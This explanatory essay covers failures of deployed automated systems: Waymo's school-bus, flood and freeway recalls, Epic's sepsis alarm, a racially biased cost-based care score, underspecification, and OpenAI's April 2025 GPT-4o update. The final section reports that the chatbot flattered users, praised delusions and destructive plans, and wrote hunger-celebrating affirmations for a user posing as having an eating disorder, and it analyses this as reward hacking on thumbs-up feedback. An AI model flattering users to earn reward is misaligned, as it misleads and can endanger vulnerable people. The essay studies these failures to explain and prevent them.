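NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, but the public record does not include an answer. The agency also marked two incident counts, the manufacturer's and the total, as confidential in its filing on the recall query, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

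Austin's figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many weeks schools were open and how many Waymo cars were in the city. The district recorded five violations in the eight weeks between 17 November and 12 January. At the earlier average of 1.5 a week there would have been about 12, and chance alone would produce five or fewer only about 2% of the time, which suggests a real improvement. But if holidays closed the schools for three of those weeks, the expected number falls to 7.5, and chance would produce five or fewer about 24% of the time. The number of Waymo cars may also have changed.

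Waymo replied to the recall query that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". The lack of citations could be strong evidence. In January the company told a local station that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters every week. If they met 2,000 a week for 20 school weeks without a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in 13,000 encounters, with 95% confidence.

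However, the lack of citations does not prove that there were no failures. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but Koopman notes that reports of violations in Atlanta depended on people seeing them happen. Waymo's first known failure did not lead to a citation. The company's claim would be much more convincing if it published the number of encounters with stopped school buses since March and every illegal pass that its own monitoring found.

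### Comparison with human drivers

When Waymo announced the recall, it said the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025). It repeated the claim in January. Koopman disagreed and suggested, from a rough calculation, that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'.

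By January, Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing school buses, 24 of them (about 0.3%) to Waymo. Waymo's record was worse than average if its cars made up less than about 0.3% of the vehicles that encountered stopped buses. Most of the 24 violations came before the repair, so they are weak evidence of whether the updated cars do better than human drivers.

An Austin police official pointed out that about 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Comparing Waymo with these drivers is somewhat unfair, because a fleet meets far more school buses than one person does. But a driver who gets a ticket can be more careful the next day, while every car in a fleet with the same software may repeat a mistake until the company changes the software.

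### Restricting where the cars drive

Austin had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused. Complying would have taken the cars out of service for more than eight hours each school day, but it would have prevented most encounters with school buses even if no one understood the defect. Koopman adds that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus-tracking services to avoid the buses.

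In 2026, Waymo responded to two other defects by restricting the use of its robotaxis. Such restrictions make the system less likely to encounter inputs on which it fails, but unlike a software repair, they do not reduce the set of those inputs.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it. That same day, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report.

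This remedy is weak because someone has to predict where the water will be. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets. The earlier restrictions had evidently not kept them away from every flood.

Freeways are easier to avoid because their locations are fixed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to the software giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards,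 failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. It restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

The ranking of goals was therefore at least a possible cause here, as it was with the school buses. In the flood, too, the car had detected the danger and still made the wrong decision. Training the object-detection components better would not by itself correct such decisions.

Waymo updated the cars' software between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car if it might be inside one. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars still entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police vehicles slowing traffic on Interstate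 280 the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

Keeping cars off freeways can quickly prevent further failures there, but it provides no evidence that a repair works. Waymo is therefore continuing to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. California will keep its ban until the company demonstrates that it has corrected the problem.

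## Two hospital algorithms: a sepsis alarm and a care-management score

When a hospital algorithm gives a very sick patient a low score, often nobody notices, because the patient might have got worse anyway. Researchers find such failures by comparing thousands of scores with what later happened to the patients, as they did for two algorithms widely used in American hospitals. The first, a sepsis alarm, had poor results, usually explained by differences between hospitals. Such differences cannot explain the failure of the second, a score for choosing patients for extra care, because it predicted its target accurately in the hospital where the researchers tested it.

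### The sepsis alarm at Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model to warn staff of sepsis early, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each piece of information in a patient's record by a weight learned from past patients and turns the sum into a risk score.

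Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reported the best-known independent test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They used the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system, who had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%.

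The study's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model reached 0.63 at Michigan. Epic's fact sheet listed 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

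With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). It caught the other 843, so only about 12% of its alerts were right. Doctors had already recognised many of those 843 cases. Wong, Otles and colleagues found just 183 in which the model identified sepsis and the patient had not received antibiotics promptly. These figures measure failures of the alarm, not injuries to patients, since a doctor can recognise and treat sepsis without an alert.

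Epic disputed the study (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). It also rejected the suggestion that the model was secret, saying that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. He attributed the disagreement to how each side defined the onset and timing of sepsis, and criticised Epic for relying on billing codes. An editorial published with the study offered a distribution-failure explanation, that a model which succeeds in one setting or period may not suit another.

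### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let $x$ be the information in a patient's record, and let $y$ be 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 otherwise. Let $p_{\text{train}}$ be probabilities in the training data and $p_{\text{use}}$ be probabilities in the hospital that uses the model.

In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes but the risk for any given record stays the same:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{use}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{use}}(y \mid x).$$

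A hospital with a large cancer centre, for example, sees more patients with weak immune systems, but each of them is as likely to develop sepsis as a similar patient elsewhere.

In label shift, sepsis becomes more or less common, while the records of patients with sepsis look as they did before, and so do the records of those without it:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y) \neq p_{\text{use}}(y), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(x \mid y) = p_{\text{use}}(x \mid y).$$

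In concept shift, the same record comes to mean a different risk:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) \neq p_{\text{use}}(y \mid x).$$

Suppose one hospital orders a lactate test only when a doctor suspects sepsis, and another orders it for nearly every emergency patient. The order is a much stronger warning sign in the first hospital, so a model trained there will give too many high scores in the second, even if patients at both are equally ill.

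Real changes usually combine all three, so the three are hard to tell apart afterwards. Michigan switched off the sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives a shift in the patient mix as one possible cause. It also notes that accurate alerts can overwhelm a ward, and more than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

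Testing one model on patients from two periods gives a cleaner estimate. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* trained a sepsis model on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, about 11 of whom would develop sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period. This loss is meaningful but much smaller than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

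### Prevalence and the worth of an alarm

Label shift can make an alarm much less useful without making it any worse at telling patients apart. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, the share of patients who develop sepsis. The sensitivity $s$ is the share of those patients whom the alarm flags, and the specificity $c$ is the share of the other patients whom it leaves alone. The share of alarms that are right, called the positive predictive value, is

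$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}.$$

A sepsis alarm with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is right less often in a hospital where sepsis is rarer. In a hospital where 10% of patients develop sepsis, 1,000 patients include 100 with sepsis, and the alarm catches 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the other 900, so 80 of its 170 alerts are correct, or 47%. In a hospital where 2% develop sepsis, it catches 16 of 20 and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980, so 16 of its 114 alerts are correct, or 14%. Nurses in the second hospital could easily conclude that the alarm was broken, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

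Label shift, a change in how common sepsis is, cannot be the main explanation at Michigan. At the prevalence there, about 36% of alerts from an alarm with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have been correct, compared with the 12% the researchers found. Label shift alone would also have left the AUC at 0.76 or above, because the AUC compares a patient who has sepsis with one who does not, so it does not depend on how many of each there are.

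Covariate shift can lower the AUC, because patients who resemble one another are harder to rank. Dutta and colleagues tested a later version of Epic's model in one health system and got an AUC of 0.90 for scores in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is already very ill.

Sensitivity and specificity also change in practice when prevalence changes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), sepsis was ten times as common among patients over 69 as among those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%). Yet only 14% of alarms for the older group were right, compared with 23% for the younger group, because specificity was 68% for older patients and 99% for younger ones. If sensitivity and specificity had been the same in both groups, alarms would have been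 right far more often for the older patients. Many older patients without sepsis evidently have records that resemble those of patients with it.

### Definitions, treatment and timing

Before attributing poor results to distribution shift, an investigator has to rule out causes that would have produced them even at the hospitals that supplied the training data.

A sepsis model's measured accuracy depends partly on how sepsis is defined. No single test establishes sepsis, so researchers infer it from combinations of lab results, antibiotics, cultures and diagnosis codes. Dutta and colleagues scored one model on the same 198,494 hospital visits under three common definitions. Prevalence was 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.9%, and the AUC was 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89 respectively. The choice of definition can therefore move the AUC by 0.09 with no change in the model or the patients. That is too little to explain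 the whole gap at Michigan, which was at least 0.13, although the older model may have been more sensitive to the definition.

Another possible explanation is that treatment had already begun. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by picking up on that suspicion when the doctor no longer needed a warning. If the developer also dates the onset of sepsis late, more of these useless warnings count as successes.

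A 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues tested this on 77,582 patients, according to 2 Minute Medicine. The original model had an AUC of 0.62 when the researchers counted scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. This fell to 0.47 when they counted only scores from before treatment, as Dutta and colleagues report. Some fall is natural because early sepsis is harder to recognise. But 0.47 is no better than chance, and differences between hospitals cannot explain the fall, since both figures come from the same patients. I think this is the most damaging result about the original model.

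When Wong, Currey and colleagues ran the original model in four health systems, using one definition throughout, its AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Researchers from Michigan and two other universities had found earlier that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). "Distribution failure" therefore fairly describes part of what went wrong, but it leaves out an input that a developer could have recognised as a problem before any hospital used the model.

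### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis, and lets each hospital retrain it on its own patients. In 2025, Currey and Tarabichi evaluated it in one hospital's emergency department and found an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the original. Three more evaluations followed in 2026. In this table, the AUC uses the highest relevant score from each hospital visit.

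| Study | Version | Visits | AUC | Sensitivity at the alert threshold | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) | Original | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) | Original | 227,091 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 60% | 7% to 14% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) | Revised, tuned locally | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
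| Dutta and colleagues (2026) | Revised, trained locally | 198,494 | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues (2026) | Revised, not tuned | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The revised version beat the original in all four of the health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied. Local training, the obvious remedy for distribution shift, was only one of the changes. Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, and addressed earlier criticisms of its method. The Tufts hospitals in Massachusetts, which Tuttle and colleagues studied, used the version without local training and still got 0.86, within the range of the locally trained versions. That suggests the other changes account for much of the improvement, though these studies did not compare versions with and without local training on the same patients.

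The problem with treatment also looks smaller. Dutta and colleagues found no loss of AUC under Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, so the model may still get some of its information from doctors' decisions to order tests.

Hospitals still differ in the alert threshold they need. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, on a scale from 0 to 100. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could catch a very different share of its sepsis cases.

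False alarms remain the main complaint. Staff in the four systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual way of calculating the AUC hides this burden. Their own per-patient analysis used each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score of the whole stay. The eight-hour window depends on knowing when sepsis will begin, which nobody at the bedside knows, and it leaves out false alarms from earlier in septic patients' stays. When the researchers instead judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24.

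Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after one goes off. In a simulation with an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. This failure comes from the muting rule, so retraining the model would not necessarily remove it.

As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. A review of independent tests of Epic's prediction tools, reported by TechTarget in 2026, found that the sepsis model had a mean AUC of 0.65. There is little evidence about patients' survival. One before-and-after study found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began, but Dutta and colleagues warn that the study relied on billing codes and that staff may simply have started to diagnose milder cases.

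### Cost as a stand-in for need

The second algorithm helped hospitals choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had data on the score's inputs, training target and outputs, and on the patients' later health. Outside researchers rarely get such access. The paper covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

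The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to give each patient a score for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether each patient would benefit.

The researchers then compared patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to be offered the same help.

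The cause was the training target. The developers wanted to find patients with great medical needs, but they trained the algorithm to predict patients' costs. Costs are easy to read from insurance claims and rise with illness, but they also depend on whether people get care. Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because access to care is unequal.

In the study, care for Black patients cost more per year on average than care for white patients ($8,442 against $7,540), but Black patients also had more chronic conditions (1.90 against 1.20). That is about $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients. This rough calculation ignores how severe the conditions were, but it shows how a correct forecast of spending can understate illness.

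The researchers' test for bias makes the same point more exactly. Let $R$ be the score and $Y$ the outcome that matters. A score treats the two groups alike if

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{white}],$$

meaning that patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. If $Y$ is the number of chronic conditions, the two sides differ. With cost as the outcome, the algorithm did about equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes in a later analysis of the data.

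The algorithm was trained to predict the wrong target, cost. This is a training shortfall even though the data may have been ample, and in dependable computing it is called a specification fault. Nothing in the study points to a coding error, and the prediction was accurate. None of the three kinds of shift is needed to explain the gap, which would have appeared even if the hospital's patients had been a random sample of the training data. More patients of the same kind would only have made the cost forecast more precise.

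Ordinary testing would not have revealed the flaw, because a developer who compared predicted with actual costs in held-back patients would have seen good results. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed even a conventional validity check, because it reliably measures how much care people use. Finding the flaw required asking whether use of care was the right thing to measure.

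### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much the gap affected who was selected. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy (NIHCM's *Research Insights*). The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation closed the gap completely, which a new training target would not necessarily do.

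They tested new targets separately and judged each by how much it narrowed the gap in chronic conditions between Black and White patients with the same score. To make the repair, a developer replaces one column of the training data, such as next year's cost, with another, such as next year's number of active chronic conditions, and retrains the same algorithm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites the study as part of the evidence that training on the true outcome, where developers can measure it, reduces racial gaps and improves predictions.

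The true outcome often can't be measured. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health, because a patient who seldom sees a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has recorded. If this is more common among Black patients, the difference between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions understates the gap in health, and a model trained on recorded conditions would still have some of the original bias.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that a stand-in target can also turn useful information into a source of error. Let $Y$ be the true outcome (need) and $Y'$ the stand-in (cost). Let $\hat{Y}_X$ be the best prediction of the stand-in from some information $X$, and $\hat{Y}_{X,Z}$ the best prediction when the developer adds one more feature $Z$. Suppose that among patients with the same $X$, the feature $Z$ goes with higher cost but lower need, or the reverse. Then, if the larger model is linear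 in $Z$,

$$E\big[(\hat{Y}_X - Y)^2\big] < E\big[(\hat{Y}_{X,Z} - Y)^2\big].$$

The model with less information is better at predicting need, although it is worse at predicting cost.

If two patients cost the same last year and one lives next door to a clinic, that patient was probably less ill, because people with a clinic nearby tend to use more care for the same illness. A model trained on cost will use the address to correctly predict that this patient will cost more next year, and so will rank the healthier patient as needier. This could not happen if cost differed from need only by random noise, and extra information would then help, as developers usually expect.

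Later research has looked for ways to catch a badly chosen label early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared three candidate labels (total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions) in a sample of 1,024 of these patients, about 3% of the data. It reports that this sample was enough to identify the label that produced the least bias. The method still depends on someone proposing a better label to compare. Training on a convenient measure can also go wrong outside medicine, as OpenAI found in 2025 with the reward signals for a version of ChatGPT.

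### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Even with the same data and target, a training procedure can produce several models that do equally well on the ordinary test, and chance can decide which one a given run produces. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called such a procedure underspecified and measured how differently these models behave outside that test.

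They contrast underspecification with a structural mismatch, such as a target or misleading clue that any good model would have to follow. A mismatch should produce the same defect in every training run, whereas underspecification produces models that fail differently. An investigator can look for underspecification by retraining the model several times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the starting weights). After confirming that the copies do equally well on the ordinary test, the investigator gives them a stress test, a set of inputs altered in a way that matters in practice.

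One of their experiments used a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the records of 703,782 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients. They trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. On the ordinary test, the versions scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure of how well they identified patients at risk.

Such records reflect hospital routine. Most patients have blood taken in the morning for a broad set of tests, while patients whose doctors are worried about them have extra samples taken at other hours. A model can therefore use the time of a test as a sign of danger, much as the sepsis alarm could use an antibiotic order. The researchers tested how much the 15 versions relied on such cues by shifting the recorded times and then also removing blood tests not directly related to kidney injury.

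The scores fell and spread further apart. Of two versions compared more closely, which differed only in their random seed, one reacted much more strongly than the other. Many predictions switched between alert and no alert, and most of these switches affected different patients or different moments in the two versions. Kidney function varies somewhat over the day, so the recorded time reflects more than hospital routine, but that cannot explain why two versions trained on the same data disagreed.

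In a preliminary follow-up, a version of the model trained without time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test. If the developers had known to look for the reliance on timing, they could have removed it without losing accuracy on that test.

The phrase "distribution failure" does not fully describe this result. The same altered records reduced the performance of some versions more than others, so the change in inputs exposed the weakness, but an arbitrary choice during training determined how severe it was. This explanation does not apply to every case. Penalised logistic regression normally has one best set of weights for given data, so an unlucky seed is an unlikely reason for the original sepsis model's failure at Michigan. Retraining the care-management score with new seeds would not have helped, because every accurate predictor of cost would have underestimated the needs of Black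 patients.

The largest language model in these experiments had 340 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. Later researchers extended the idea from classifiers to agents, as in the CoinRun and maze experiments. Hospitals have also followed part of the practical advice, which was to test each model in the setting where it will be used. Mass General Brigham and the Tufts hospitals ran the revised sepsis model with its scores hidden from staff while researchers measured its performance.

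D'Amour and colleagues also warned that a stress test describes one trained model, not the method that produced it. This matters more when every hospital trains its own version, because a good result at one hospital does not show that another hospital's model is sound. A hospital that retrains its model will have to test it again.

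## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI went back to an earlier version within days. It says that several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement, together shifted what training rewarded. A mistake in retraining ChatGPT's model can reach hundreds of millions of people, far more than the patients put at risk when a hospital retrains its sepsis model and the new version is worse.

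### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon reported that ChatGPT uncritically praised almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Researchers call such excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. In one case, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. Bloomberg reported the case, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells it.

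By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a brief failure could affect many of them.

In a brief account published on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May, which is the main source for what happened inside the company. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found the first account thin but compared the second to a good postmortem of a software outage. OpenAI did not publish the reward settings or the test results, so outsiders cannot check its explanation.

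### Training on people's reactions

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue text. It then trains the model on good answers written by people or other models. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts and each answer receives a score as its reward.

The difficulty is in the scoring, because no formula measures directly whether advice is good. Developers commonly train a second network, called a reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers. If it gives answers $a$ and $b$ the scores $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, the usual method takes the probability that a person prefers $a$ to be

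$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. When one answer then scores one point higher than another, people should choose it about 73% of the time. If people tend to choose the more flattering of two answers, the reward model will learn to score flattery highly.

OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. One signal reflects the Model Spec, which is the company's public description of how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. A thumbs-down often points to a real mistake, so the signal contained useful information. But a click records what someone thinks of an answer right after reading it, before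 acting on the advice.

### How a second reward changes the winner

Suppose a user describes a plan to leave a secure job and open a shop with borrowed money. One possible answer points out the risks, and another calls the plan brave and inspired. The main reward signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the total rewards are

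$$R_{\text{candid}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w.$$

The candid answer wins as long as $w$ is below one third. In general, if the candid answer leads by $d$ on the main signal and trails by $u$ on the thumbs signal, flattery wins once

$$w > \frac{d}{d+u}.$$

A $w$ of 0.3 is therefore just low enough to be safe. Now suppose another change to training makes the main signal slightly worse at distinguishing the two answers, so that the flattering one scores 0.7 on it. The threshold for $w$ then falls from one third to one fifth.

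| Training | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| With thumbs signal only | 0.71 | 0.69 | Candid |
| With weaker main signal only | 0.80 | 0.70 | Candid |
| With both changes | 0.71 | 0.76 | Flattering |

These numbers are invented, but they match the outline of OpenAI's explanation. The company tests many adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. The April adjustments included better use of feedback, fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

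In a fault tree, an AND gate would join the two changes in the example. Neither change alone would be a cut set (a set of events sufficient to cause the failure), so testing them one at a time would not reveal the failure. Waymo's school-bus failure also required both a new prediction method and an old ranking of goals.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It could test the explanation directly by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and measuring the flattery in each version. It would need to repeat each run with several random seeds to rule out chance differences. OpenAI mentions no such experiment in either of its accounts.

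Using the thumbs signal resembles using cost as a label for medical need, since in both cases developers trained on something easy to record that only partly matched what they wanted. The failure also fits a broad definition of reward hacking, because flattery earned reward without giving the user good advice. It fits "distribution failure" less well, because the feedback came from ChatGPT's own users, and more of it would have taught the model to flatter more reliably. OpenAI said that people were asking for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, so the operational profile had changed too. That change made flattery more dangerous, but it does not explain why the update increased it.

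### Favourable numbers and uneasy testers

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What OpenAI looked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed sets of prompts, such as mathematics, coding and chat | Generally good results |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No reported obstacle to release |
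| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testing | Whether the model felt right in conversation | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | | None in the release process |

The A/B test, which gave some users the new version and others the old one, looks like the strongest of these checks because real users' questions should have been close to the operational profile. But OpenAI's measurements included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. If people like flattery, their clicks will push training towards flattery and also make the flattering version look good in the test.

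Training and the A/B test both depended on users recognising a bad answer, so the test was not an independent check of the training. This is a common-cause failure, as when two smoke detectors fail because they share a power supply. A larger test with the same measurements would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the update.

The expert testers were more independent. They were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec and judged the conversations against it. However, OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but neither had led to a release test.

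### Training, testing or the decision to release

OpenAI's managers had to weigh favourable measurements against the unease of a few testers. They released the update, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The failure began, in one sense, with the training that produced the sycophancy, but the lack of a test for it was a more serious lapse. Developers cannot fully predict what a new mix of rewards will do, and a release process exists partly to catch behaviour they did not expect. OpenAI had reason to expect sycophancy, because it had written a rule against it and knew that GPT-4o was prone to it.

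A sycophancy test might still not have stopped the release. At the time, OpenAI used its evaluations of misbehaviour such as hallucination and deception mostly to track progress and seldom to block a model, so it might have only weighed a poor sycophancy score against users' approval. The main fault was therefore probably in its release rules, which let good average ratings outweigh a concern that nobody had measured.

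The decision also looks poor given what the managers knew at the time. If they thought there was a one in ten chance that the testers had noticed something serious, waiting was worthwhile as long as a bad release would do more than ten times as much harm as a delay. Another week of conversations with the model would have done little harm, and the update was not urgent. Avižienis and colleagues would class the unexpected effect of the combined rewards as a mistake and the release of the model as a bad decision.

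### Experiments on flattery

The best evidence on how flattery affects people comes from randomised experiments. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Roughly half the chatbots were sycophantic, approving of users' actions about as often as commercial models did, and the rest were not. Afterwards, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was about half a point lower.

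In a second experiment, 804 people read an invented dispute and a single chatbot answer. The effects were larger, at about two points for people's belief that they were in the right and nearly one and a half for their willingness to repair the relationship. Both experiments measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not what they did. The researchers also chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, so the results do not show how often flattery leads to delusions or self-harm.

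These experiments also support OpenAI's account of the thumbs signal. Participants in both rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Training on such ratings will reward flattery even if nobody at the company wants it.

Flattery can also harm people by removing a correction they would otherwise have received. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with a chatbot that was either more or less sycophantic. The less sycophantic one changed more of their wrong beliefs into correct or neutral ones. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people who chatted with an ordinary model moved from their initial leaning towards the middle, compared with a control group, but those who chatted with a more sycophantic version showed no clear movement. The flattery mostly cancelled the moderating effect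 of an ordinary conversation and does not seem to have made people more extreme.

Delusions are much harder to study in an experiment, for ethical reasons. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) instead simulates users who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. To see how such a user can go wrong, suppose someone gives a false idea a 10% chance of being true, and a chatbot offers five pieces of evidence chosen because they fit the idea. If the user treats each piece as neutral evidence that doubles the odds, the odds rise from 1:9 to 32:9, or 78% confidence. The user's only mistake is assuming that the chatbot did not select the evidence to please them.

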